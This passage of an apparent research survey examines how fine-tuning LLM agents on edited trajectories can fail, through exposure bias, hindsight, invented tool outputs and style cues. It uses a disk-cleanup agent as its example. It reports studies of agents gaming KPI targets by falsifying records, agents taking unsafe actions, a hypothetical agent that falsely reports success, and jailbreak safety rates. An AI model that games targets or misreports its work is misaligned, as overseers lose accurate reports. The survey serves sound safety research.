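Larger models lost less accuracy over long runs, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the researchers added mistakes to it.

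The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that think before they answer, which were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get answers right rather than to continue a text plausibly. Another is that the prompt left out their reasoning from earlier turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not have the same benefit, and asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped.

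This is encouraging for agents that reason before they act, but it may not fully apply to them. In the adding task, a model needs only the last total and can ignore the rest of its history, whereas an agent cleaning a disk has to remember what it has already deleted and what the user told it. The benefit of reasoning also varies between tasks. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, a logic test.

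The condition with a fully correct history matters most for rewritten demonstrations, because when an editor removes every mistake, the agent is trained only on correct histories.

### Errors in the history of an agent

Sinha and colleagues also searched annotated records of failed agent runs for repeated mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, 33% in the shopping benchmark WebShop, and 20% in GAIA, a test for general assistants. These figures depend on subjective judgments about which steps were wrong, and a hard task could produce the same pattern.

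A year later, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld for *The Cost of Failure*. The model succeeded in 40.1% of the runs that had no failed commands, but in only 6.7% of those where failed commands and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. To test whether the errors themselves did harm, the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted failed commands into the history, leaving the simulated house and the number of remaining actions unchanged. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns of the same length.

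| Turns inserted | Paused at | Change after failed commands (points) | Change after neutral turns (points) | Extra loss from errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 25% | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 50% | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 25% | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 50% | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

The errors themselves had only a small effect, which did not clearly grow with their number. With three inserted turns, most of the loss came from the extra length. Deleting one failed turn that the agent had produced itself raised success by 2.0–2.5 points, and deleting two raised it by 13.6–20.0 points. The two figures come from different sets of runs, and deletion also shortens the history, so the difference doesn't show that errors become much more harmful in pairs.

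The inserted commands had no effect on the house, but an agent that deletes "old-runs" has to deal with a changed disk as well as a changed history. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentRewind* that early errors can spread through both and may be hard to reverse. Their software saves matching checkpoints of the two, so an agent can return to an earlier point and try again with what it has learned.

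Small models usually have to act on a history that already contains errors. In *ReflectPO* (2026), an AI judge found explicit errors in 79% of Qwen3-8B's runs on BFCL-v3 and 96% on τ²-bench, both tests of multi-turn tool use. The model had limited ability to recover from these errors.

Seeing an earlier error in its history may also help an agent if it fixed that error. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looks at agents that had already recovered from one error during a run. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. This doesn't prove that the first recovery helped, since an agent that is good at fixing one kind of error will tend to fix it every time.

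### Passing one test and failing the other

The disk agent shows how a model can do well on a fixed-prefix test and badly in a free run. The numbers here are invented. After training on edited records, the agent receives the first five turns of such a record, and in 99% of trials it checks the folder before deleting anything. In a free run, it makes ten decisions about deleting folders. Even if it checks 99% of the time at each decision, about 10% of runs will contain an unchecked deletion. Repetition alone produces this gap, even without exposure bias.

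Now suppose that in 30% of its runs the agent first clears a download cache without listing what is in it. This does no harm, but the editor removed all such shortcuts from the training data. After taking one, the agent checks folders only 80% of the time. About 89% of these runs will then contain an unchecked deletion, as will 33% of all runs. The fixed-prefix score stays at 99% because the edited history contains no shortcut.

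A tester could find the problem by taking prefixes from the agent's own runs. The score would be 80% on the histories with a shortcut. The result depends on who produced the prefix, so a fixed-prefix test on edited records can be misleading even though the method is sound.

*AURA-Eval* (2026) is a fixed-prefix test for safety. In a subset of 150 scenarios, all four models tested had a rate of unsafe actions 16 to 60 percentage points higher when there was no safe way to continue the task. In a free run, an agent's own earlier steps can put it in such a position. The scores also depend on the prompt. When it no longer required the model to write a thought before acting, the rate of unsafe actions rose by 0.6 to 10.7 points.

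But free-running tests can miss rare failures. If 1% of runs are unsafe, a tester who samples 50 runs has a 61% chance of seeing no unsafe ones. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a systematic search through the actions an agent is reasonably likely to take and the environment's responses to them. This method found unsafe runs that ordinary sampling had missed. A fixed-prefix test can also help with rare dangers because it starts the agent in the dangerous situation.

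Safety studies seldom score one fine-tuned agent both step by step and over full runs on the same tasks, though this would be the most informative test. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) comes close. It measures how often attacks on an agent succeed and, separately, how the agent continues from fixed points just before an action. However, it steers the internal activations of Qwen3.5-9B instead of fine-tuning the model, and it uses the two measures to compare sources of safe target answers. No attacks succeeded when the targets were the model's own safe answers, but 36.7% succeeded when the targets came from Kimi K2.5.

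### A small study in which safe examples did not help

Uyar, in *First-Unsafe-Step Counterfactual DPO for KPI-Gaming in Autonomous LLM Agents*, reports a case in which agents misbehaved more often after training on safe steps. KPI-gaming means cheating to reach a target (a key performance indicator), for example by falsifying records. Uyar ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 384 times on 24 scenarios in which a target conflicts with a rule, and found serious violations in 36 runs. A program located the first seriously unsafe step in each of these runs, and templates supplied safe replacements. This gave 72 training examples from only nine scenarios.

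Uyar then trained one copy of the model on the safe steps with SFT and a second copy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the safe step more likely relative to the unsafe one. The test had eight new scenarios with two variants each. Every model ran each variant three times, for a total of 48 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with a serious violation | Runs that reached the target |
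|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 (6.25%) | 12.5% |
| After DPO | 6 (12.5%) | 0% |
| After SFT | 9 (18.75%) | 0% |

The difference between three violations and nine is weak evidence of harm. If SFT had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about 12% of the time, even if all the runs were independent. The runs aren't independent, because each variant appears three times, so the original model's three violations could all come from a single variant.

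The study doesn't show that exposure bias caused the failure either. Each training example paired a safe step with the original model's own history up to the unsafe step. The examples therefore lack the later turns of an edited record, where the mismatch begins. Other explanations are at least as plausible. The trained models never reached a target, so the training may have damaged their general ability. The safe steps also came from templates, and the test scenarios were new. Uyar doesn't report a fixed-prefix score, which could have shown whether the model had learned the safe steps at all.

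Uyar's explanation is a shortage of data. A weak model rarely completes a violation that takes several steps, so its runs contain few unsafe steps to correct.

### The agent's own mistakes or an unfamiliar task

An agent that fails in new scenarios may be reacting badly to its own earlier steps, or it may never have learned what safe behavior looks like on that kind of task. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, isolate the second cause. They trained a small Llama 3.2 model to imitate a teacher, GPT-5.2, on customer-record tasks. The teacher's prompt contained safety requirements, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, in one condition but not the other. They then compared the student's outputs with the teacher's on identical inputs, so the student's earlier mistakes could not affect the result.

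| Teacher | Imitation error on tasks seen in training | Imitation error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With safety requirements | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Without safety requirements | 15.77 | 16.93 |

The two teachers were about equally easy to copy on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and by 7% with the other. A simulated quadcopter showed the same pattern. On new destinations, the error was about 25 when the teacher ignored safety, 145 when it avoided dangerous areas and 194 when it prepared for disturbances such as gusts of wind.

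Slutzky and colleagues argue that how to act safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to complete it. They prove a version of this for a simple class of control problems. Under technical conditions, a small change in the task in these problems can require a much larger change in the best safe controller than in the best ordinary one. The customer-record experiment measures how closely the student copied its teacher, not how often it acted unsafely. Still, it shows that an agent can fail on a new task before making any mistakes of its own.

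No published study seems to isolate the first cause's effect on safety. Wang and colleagues isolate its effect on task success, and their method would need little change to test safety. Researchers could train an agent on edited disk records, give it the same kinds of disk tasks, and pause each run before a risky deletion. They could then replace the careless steps in the agent's history with careful ones that leave the disk in the same state. If the agent checked the folder more often with the edited history than with the original, its own earlier carelessness must have been part of the problem, since the task and the disk would be the same in both cases.

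## How hindsight, invented observations and foreign style weaken an edited trajectory

An agent can learn the wrong lesson from an edited record before it acts on its own. The editor who repairs turn 6 of the disk run knows how the run ended, may leave tool outputs from the original run in place, and writes in a different style from the agent. Researchers have run good experiments on hindsight in mathematics and some on invented tool outputs, but almost none on changes of style within an agent's run.

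### What a student learns from an editor with hindsight

Suppose an editor reviews many disk runs in which the agent deleted a large folder without looking inside. In 30% of them, the folder held something irreplaceable. The editor replaces the deletion with a question to the user only in those runs, although their first five turns look the same as in the others.

The student can't reproduce these choices, so it learns their average. Write r for the facts that only the editor knows and q for the editor's policy. According to *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the best student under forward KL, the divergence that SFT corresponds to, is

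π(a | s) = Σᵣ P(r | s) · q(a | s, r)

This student asks 30% of the time, whatever the folder contains, so it deletes 70% of the irreplaceable folders unchecked. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) shows that the gap training can't close equals the mutual information between the action and r, which measures how much the editor's action reveals about the hidden facts. Here the gap is 0.61 per decision, in the units of the training loss, and a larger model or more records of the same kind would not reduce it. If the editor asked before deleting any folder, whatever it contained, the gap would be zero. Both papers are about distillation on the student's own text, but the averaging argument applies after any history, including one from a fixed record.

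Hindsight can also distort what the student predicts after it acts. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) give the example of two boxes in *Shaking the foundations*, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box, so a model trained on the expert's behavior learns that a prize follows whichever box one opens. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty. It treats its own action as evidence about something it didn't know when it acted, which Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

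With o for the observation that follows action a, the two ways of updating on what happened are

If the expert chose a: P(r | a, o) ∝ P(r) · P(a | r) · P(o | r, a)

If the student chose a: P(r | do(a), o) ∝ P(r) · P(o | r, a)

The notation do(a) marks an action chosen without knowledge of r. Such an action carries no information about r, so the factor P(a | r) drops out. SFT on the expert's records teaches the student the first formula, but the student will need the second.

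In the disk records, every unchecked deletion that survived the editing was harmless. By the first formula, a student that has just deleted a folder should conclude that the folder certainly didn't matter, when there is still a 30% chance that it did. A delete command usually prints nothing whether or not the folder mattered, so the output doesn't correct the error. Such an agent might well report success when it should stop and look for a backup.

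That prediction is an inference, since Ortega and colleagues worked with toy problems. In one, an imitator had to find the best of five slot machines. When it treated its own earlier choices as the expert's, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the three sample runs it settled on the wrong machine. With the second formula, it was mostly choosing the right machine by the end of all three runs.

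More demonstrations don't solve this problem, even if they include every possible sequence of events. Ortega and colleagues propose that an expert who knows r label the student's own runs. This resembles DAgger, but a student that copies its expert perfectly has little need of DAgger, while the bias from hidden facts remains however good the student is. They add that the effect is negligible if the observations reveal the hidden facts. Listing a folder would often reveal them, but an agent that deletes files without looking never sees the listing.

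### The wrong cue

A student can also go wrong when every relevant fact is in view. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving model whose camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's behavior very well but is useless on the road, where the light stays off until the model brakes. A model that can't see the dashboard drives better because it has to watch for pedestrians.

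In one study, researchers trained driving models with and without a record of the car's recent path. The model with the record did better on a fixed-prefix test, predicting held-out demonstrations with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99. But in a free run on the road, it drove about half as far and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other model.

Edited records may contain a similar cue. If the editor repairs several careless steps in each record, careful steps come in groups, so an earlier check predicts another one. A student could learn to check folders when it has already checked something, instead of when it is about to delete something. It would then continue carelessly after a careless start. No published study seems to have tested this on edited agent runs, but robots and driving models show related behavior. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation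 Histories* (2020) tries to solve the "copycat problem", in which a policy that sees its history learns to repeat its previous action.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate problem or a form of covariate shift. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each case has so far needed its own fix, unless developers pay for the general remedy, which is to query an expert during the student's runs.

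### Evidence of hindsight in language models

The closest experiment to SFT on edited records comes from mathematics. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write two sets of 800 correct answers, one unaided and the other with a correct solution in its prompt. They then trained a copy of the model on each set, without the solutions in the prompt, and tested both copies on four mathematics benchmarks.

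| Training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Answers written unaided | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct and came from the same model, so neither errors nor another model's style can explain the drop. Kim and colleagues blame the loss of expressed doubt. On a sample of 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 183 times per answer when it worked unaided and 9 times when it could see the solution. The aided answers were also much shorter, which could explain part of the drop. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), models also got worse after training on their own correct answers, written with expressions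 of doubt suppressed. On AIME24, a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 50% to 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 80% to 43%.

A teacher's hidden information sometimes shows in its students' output. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students that saw only a question wrote phrases like "the given solution", which made sense only for a teacher with the solution in its prompt. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in multi-turn tasks, agents trained to match a teacher with privileged instructions acted confidently without the information they needed and did worse than before training.

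None of these experiments measured safety, but an agent that is unsure about a folder can act on that doubt by looking inside. If an editor writes "this folder holds the only copy of the experiments, so I will ask" before the agent has opened the folder, the action is safe, but the agent could not have known the reason for it. A student trained on this example may learn to make such claims about folders it hasn't opened, or to skip the check when it has no such reason.

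The harm depends on the kind of information. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a finding that self-distillation works when the extra information is a rule shared across tasks, and fails when it is specific to one task, such as the answer to a problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, draws a similar lesson from robotics, where privileged information helps if the student can recover it from what it perceives. The rule "Ask before deleting any folder you haven't inspected" meets both conditions.

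Developers can also filter the data, as *AgentOmnia* (2026) does by discarding trajectories whose reasoning relies on information the agent could not see. But such a filter would miss the editor who repairs only the harmful deletions, because each question to the user looks reasonable on its own and the problem lies in the deletions the editor left in. A simple precaution is to have the editor review every deletion, harmful or not, while seeing only the history up to that step.

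Some developers use hindsight on purpose. *Meissa* (2026), a medical agent, trains on both real-time records and retellings by a model that already knows the outcome. The retellings keep the original sequence of actions, so hindsight affects only the explanations of those actions.

### Tool outputs from a run that did not happen

Suppose the editor replaces only the action at turn 6 and leaves the rest of the disk record unchanged. The agent now asks whether it can delete "old-runs" and gets no answer. At turn 7 it measures the disk and finds 60 GB more free space, and at turn 8 it tells the user that the job is done. The loss mask normally keeps the student from learning to predict the impossible measurement, but the student still learns the actions around it, so it learns to ask for permission and then carry on without it. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) recommends training on the outputs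 as well, so that agents keep their knowledge of what actions do. Here, that would train the student to predict a false output.

This harm is inferred from how the loss works. Ending the record at the edit easily avoids it, because no later outputs remain to contradict the edit. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* does something similar with file-system tasks. Its researchers saved 78 histories from just before the agent's response to the final request, dropped two in which the harm had already happened, and attached safe target actions to the rest. They generated these targets for each task rather than each history, so a target may not fit everything that happened in a particular run. Ending the record at the edit also means that the student has no examples of what to do after the user replies.

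Re-running the environment from the edit gives true outputs, as in Yin and colleagues' repairs. This requires an environment that can return to its state at turn 5, which is feasible for a disk image but not for a live website or a sent email. Someone also has to choose new actions, because the original turns 7 and 8 were based on the folder being gone. The user is part of the environment too, so a person or a simulation still has to answer the agent's question.

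The easiest way to continue an edited trajectory is to have a model invent the tool outputs. Builders of safety data already do this for guard models, which judge another agent's actions. *StepGuard* (2026) branches safe versions off an unsafe run just before the risky step and continues them in a simulated environment. In *RePolicy* (2026), a model writes the whole trajectory, including the tool outputs.

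Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such inventions are in *EnvSimBench*. They gave seven leading models the full state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the tool's output and the resulting changes. When the call changed nothing, the models got the new state right at least 97% of the time. Accuracy fell sharply when the call changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 got the state right in 22% of cases with one or two changes, 8.5% with three to six, and 4% with seven or more. Yet its output text was exactly right in 80% of the cases with one or two changes. An invented record can therefore read well while the state behind it is wrong, and later outputs based on that state may contradict earlier ones. The scoring and setup were somewhat harsh, since one wrong detail counted as a failure and the models ran without extended reasoning.

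In the disk example, the safe action is to list the folder's contents, which changes nothing. But Liu and colleagues' models had access to the state of the system, whereas nobody recorded what was in "old-runs" before the agent deleted it. A model given the disastrous outcome might invent a file called "only-copy-of-results", and the student would learn to be careful when the danger is obvious. Hindsight would then distort the environment's half of the record too. The simulator in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) faces a similar risk in search tasks, because it has access to the answer the agent is looking for. Its reasoning includes steps to avoid revealing that answer in response to unrelated queries.

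Invented outputs can still be useful. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote complete trajectories without running any tools. SFT on this data raised Qwen3-8B's average on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench from 23.8 to 49.3, which shows that a student can learn to use tools from outputs that no tool produced. Training on the original records that inspired the invented ones gave only 35.7, but there were about 5,000 original records and 90,000 invented ones, so the comparison doesn't show that invention is better. These tests measure task success, so they also don't show whether a student can learn when a deletion is dangerous.

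### When the edit sounds like someone else

An agent might write short notes such as "clearing old-runs next", while its editor writes "Before proceeding, I should verify the contents of this directory." In the training data, a check always follows the formal opening. The student can then learn to check before deleting and to check after writing "Before proceeding", two habits that are hard to tell apart. If it starts turn 6 in its own voice when it works alone, the second habit won't prompt a check.

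The cue can also come from earlier turns. If careful steps follow other turns in the editor's voice, the agent may learn to rely on that voice as a cue for caution, as with the brake light, but the voice will never appear in the agent's own runs. Both mechanisms are inferences from the research on causal confusion. A direct test would be to have the same editor also reword some harmless steps, so that the style no longer predicts caution, and see whether the agent becomes safer in free runs.

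A more common approach is to make the target text more like the student's own writing, which may also avoid some of the loss of ability that comes with another model's style. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the student write its own response to each question, using the reference answer as a guide. They then trained the student on its response, without the reference answer in the prompt. For mathematics, they kept the original answer whenever the student's response reached a different result.

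In their safety tests, Llama-2-7b-chat responded safely to 99.8% of harmful requests before training. This fell to 82.1% after ordinary SFT on grade-school math problems and to 87.1% after training on the rewritten answers. With a jailbreak, which is text designed to defeat the model's safeguards, the rate fell from 88.9% to 54.8% with the original answers and 65.6% with the rewrites. After training on Dolly, a set of general instructions, the jailbreak figures were 26.5% with the original answers and 72.7% with the rewrites. Yang and colleagues identified safe responses by keywords, which is a crude measure, and the requests were single questions with no tools. The tests also measured how well a model keeps the safety it already has, whereas an edited agent record is supposed to teach something new.

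Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, point out a weakness in this method. Text that comes naturally to the student with the reference answer in view may be unnatural without it. So they train a separate rewriter, which consists of the student's frozen weights plus a small set of adjustable ones. For each question x with reference answer y*, it writes ten candidates, and reinforcement learning makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward for a candidate y is

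r = r_task · (1 + λ₁ · r_dist + λ₂ · r_div)

- r_task is 1 if the final answer is correct and another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges the reasoning to be sound. Otherwise it is 0, and so is the whole reward.
- r_dist is higher if the original student finds the candidate more natural. It depends on the average loss per token, −(1/|y|) · Σₜ log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), compared with the other valid candidates for the same question. The reference answer y* does not appear in this formula.
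- r_div rewards a candidate that differs in meaning from the other valid ones, so that the rewriter doesn't settle on a single template.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. After training, the rewriter produces one version of each answer for SFT, and the original answer replaces any version that fails the r_task check.

The table gives average scores on mathematics, the subject of the training, followed by average scores on general knowledge and reasoning.

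| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.4 / 27.3 | 18.9 / 45.2 | 10.6 / 40.5 |
| SFT on original answers | 15.4 / 22.6 | 21.8 / 37.3 | 15.4 / 32.8 |
| SFT on rewrites by Yang and colleagues' method | 13.8 / 23.8 | 19.8 / 40.3 | 13.8 / 35.4 |
| SFT on the trained rewriter's answers | 15.1 / 25.9 | 21.1 / 43.2 | 16.5 / 37.6 |

The trained rewriter kept most of the gain in mathematics and lost much less general ability. Without r_dist, the 3B model's general score fell from 43.2 to 39.4, so closeness to the student's own writing does seem to matter. Part of the trained rewriter's advantage over the older method may come from failing less often, since 75% of its answers for this model passed the check, compared with 66% for the older method.

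Wang and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and medical questions, but did not test agents or safety. No human checked the model that judged the reasoning. For the disk records, r_task would have to measure whether the agent acts safely, which is harder than comparing a final answer. The method might reduce traces of hindsight, because a phrase like "the only copy of the experiments" is unlikely given only the first five turns, but it would not fix an editor's choice of which deletions to change.

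There is also a limit to how natural a safety edit can be, because the original agent's most natural turn 6 is the deletion. A rewriter can put the check into the agent's own words and get a good average score over a hundred tokens. But the few tokens that replace the delete command with a listing must still be unlikely for the original agent, since otherwise the turn would not have needed correcting.

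## Measuring the distance between edited trajectories and the agent's own

An edited turn and the history before it can each be unlikely for the agent, and an edit can be small by one of these measures but large by the other. Suppose the disk agent looks inside a folder before deleting it in only 1% of its runs. An editor replaces every unchecked deletion at turn 6 with a check, worded as the agent would have worded it. The edited action has a log loss of −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the agent writes 2,000 tokens in the whole record, the edit adds only 0.0023 nats per token. But from turn 7 on, every edited record has a check in its history, which is true of only 1% of the agent's own runs.

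The other 99% of its runs continue from an unchecked deletion, which never appears in the edited data. An average over the edited records can't reveal this gap because it covers only the histories in those records. To find the gap, a developer has to run the agent, then run it again after training, since a successful edit changes which histories the agent reaches.

Write π(a | s) for the agent, as before, and ρ(a | s) for how often action a follows history s in the edited records. If the tasks and the environment are the same in both cases, their probabilities cancel. The log ratio for reaching history sₜ and then taking action aₜ is

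Σᵢ log( ρ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π(aᵢ | sᵢ) ) + log( ρ(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ) ), for i from 1 to t − 1

The sum is the distance of the history, and the last term is the distance of the action. In the disk example, the distance of the history is 0 at turn 6 and 4.6 at turn 7.

### Perplexity and KL divergence

The cheapest measure of the action distance is the perplexity of the target text under the student:

perplexity = exp( −(1/m) · Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | s, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) )

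Measuring the student's perplexity on the trajectories takes one pass over the existing records and no new runs. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which trains reasoning models on their own safe answers, reports a perplexity of 1.55 for such answers under Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 7.35 for a teacher-written safety dataset. The log of perplexity is the average log loss, which is the sum of the text source's entropy and its forward KL divergence from the student. A source that repeats one stock refusal has very little entropy, so at the same perplexity it is farther from the student than a varied source.

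For a short edit, perplexity is more useful when measured on the edited turn alone, or on the few tokens that name the command. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weeks to Hours* that the failed attempts and second thoughts in long reasoning traces make perplexity unreliable for selection, so they choose a teacher by the student's loss on the first tokens of each trace. This method wouldn't work for an edited record, because its first tokens come from the original agent.

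Another measure is the reverse KL divergence between the student and a teacher q, averaged at each turn t:

Dₜ = average over sₜ of KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ q(· | sₜ) )

Measuring this distance requires both models' probabilities at every token. A human editor has no such probabilities, and many companies don't release those of their models. The result also depends on which histories are averaged. Averaging over the edited records gives only an action distance, while averaging over the student's rollouts shows how far apart the two models are in the situations the student creates.

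While training a 4-billion-parameter coding agent, Li and colleagues ran the student once on each of 100 software tasks and averaged the reverse KL over its tokens. During SFT on the teacher's runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. With DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. Li and colleagues attribute the rebound to covariate shift. Overfitting to a fixed set of records could have the same effect, but it should also raise the divergence on the teacher's own histories. Measuring the divergence on both the student's and the teacher's histories would therefore distinguish the two explanations.

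### Why likelihood ratios fail on long texts

In principle, a developer could correct for both distances by giving each edited record a weight equal to its likelihood ratio:

w = Πⱼ π(yⱼ | s, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) / ρ(yⱼ | s, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

The product runs over all the tokens that the agent or editor wrote. Computing it takes one pass of each model, provided the editor is a model whose probabilities are known.

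The trouble is that small gaps multiply. If each token is, on average, 0.1 nats less likely under the agent than under the editor, the gap over 1,000 tokens is 100 nats. The text is then e¹⁰⁰ times, or about 3 × 10⁴³ times, as likely to come from the editor as from the agent. This would do little harm if every record had the same ratio, but two such records with gaps of 0.10 and 0.11 nats per token have weights that differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size:

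ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size for these two records is 1.0001, so the second record contributes almost nothing. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that training updates become erratic when the effective sample size collapses. Reinforcement learning systems therefore often cap extreme weights, which introduces some bias.

Another common fix is to take the geometric mean of the token ratios, but *VESPO* (2026) points out that this ignores length. A gap of 0.1 nats per token gives a 10-token text and a 1,000-token text the same weight, although the true ratios are e and e¹⁰⁰. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in weighting each token by its own ratio, which keeps the variance low but leaves out the correction for the text before it, which is the history distance. Multiplying the ratios up to the current token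 restores that correction with less variance than the ratio of the full text. The product still grows with the length of the history, so the late turns of a long run remain a problem.

Effective sample size can also look perfect when the data are badly incomplete. In the disk example, every edited record has a weight of about 0.01. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size equals the number of records, which is the highest possible value. The problem shows up in the average weight, which is the share of the agent's runs that the edited data could contain. Here it is about 0.01 instead of 1, so about 99% of the agent's runs can't appear in the edited data, and reweighting can't supply them.

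### How far trained agents drift from their expert

Comparing meanings instead of token probabilities avoids these products. An embedding model turns each history into a vector, and the Fréchet distance compares two sets of vectors by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each. With means μ and covariance matrices C, it is

FD = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ )

The main effort is collecting many runs from both sources. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, did this for coding agents. Their two student models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, had already learned to imitate runs by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They picked 10 software tasks at random and collected 50 rollouts per model at temperature 0.1. They embedded the history at each turn as a vector of 4,096 numbers. For every turn, they formed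 groups of 10 vectors, fitted a Gaussian to each group, and averaged the Fréchet distance between student and expert groups over all such pairs.

For both students, the distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. The distance between samples of the expert's own runs stayed very low, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the rise. Using KL divergence showed similar trends.

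This is good evidence that imitation training doesn't keep an agent close to its expert's trajectory, but weaker evidence that the agent's choices get worse as a run goes on. The history retains every earlier difference, so a student could drift steadily away from the expert even if it departed from it equally often at every turn. Only runs that are still going contribute to the late turns, and open models like the students tend to get stuck in loops. Ten vectors also can't determine a covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions, so the shape of the curve is more informative than its height.

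The method could also be applied to edited records, with two samples of the agent's own runs as the baseline. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses this kind of baseline with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to match the other. The measure separated 33 of 52 pairs of trajectory groups, including most of those that differed in environment, kind of instruction or demonstrator. A one-turn edit is much subtler than these differences. A trajectory that lists "old-runs" and one that deletes it differ by one short command in a long history, so their embeddings may be almost identical.

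Leaving out the agent's reasoning may help when measuring distance. *Divergent Paths* (2026) found that the reasoning added no useful signal, so it embeds only actions and the environment's responses. It predicts whether an unfinished run will fail by comparing its distance from the average failed run with its distance from the average successful one. A developer could try the same comparison with safe and unsafe runs.

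Another option is to train a classifier to tell edited histories from the agent's own, which requires rollouts and usually a small extra model. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is

½ · (1 + TV), where TV = ½ · Σₛ |P_edited(s) − P_agent(s)|

TV is the total variation distance. In the disk example, the best accuracy is 50% (chance) at turn 6 and 99.5% at turn 7. But the classifier may be too sensitive. If the editor always writes "Before proceeding", the classifier can separate the sets perfectly even if that phrase does no harm. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) therefore uses several kinds of measure, including whether a judge can pick out the teacher's answer and whether teacher and student differ in how they comply with unsafe requests.

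### Which trajectories a student learns from

The closest data aren't necessarily the best training data, since a student has little to learn from text it would have written anyway. A method called GRAPE, which *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes, nevertheless keeps whichever correct answer is most probable under the untrained student. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested how well this kind of criterion works. They had 11 teachers solve 5,000 mathematics problems, trained five students on each teacher's solutions, and compared the students' results with metrics calculated from the data. Average surprisal, which is the logarithm of perplexity, had a rank correlation of only 0.49 with the results. Their own metric, the rank-surprisal ratio, reached 0.86:

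RSR = Σₖ min(rankₖ, 100) / Σₖ surprisalₖ

A token has rank 1 if it is the student's most likely choice, rank 2 if it is the second most likely, and so on. A low ratio is good because it indicates text that the student would probably not have written, but whose tokens were still among its leading alternatives. If the student gives the listing command a probability of 1% and ranks it second, that token's ratio is 2/4.6, or 0.43. An odd word with a probability of one in a million and a rank beyond 100 has a ratio of about 7.

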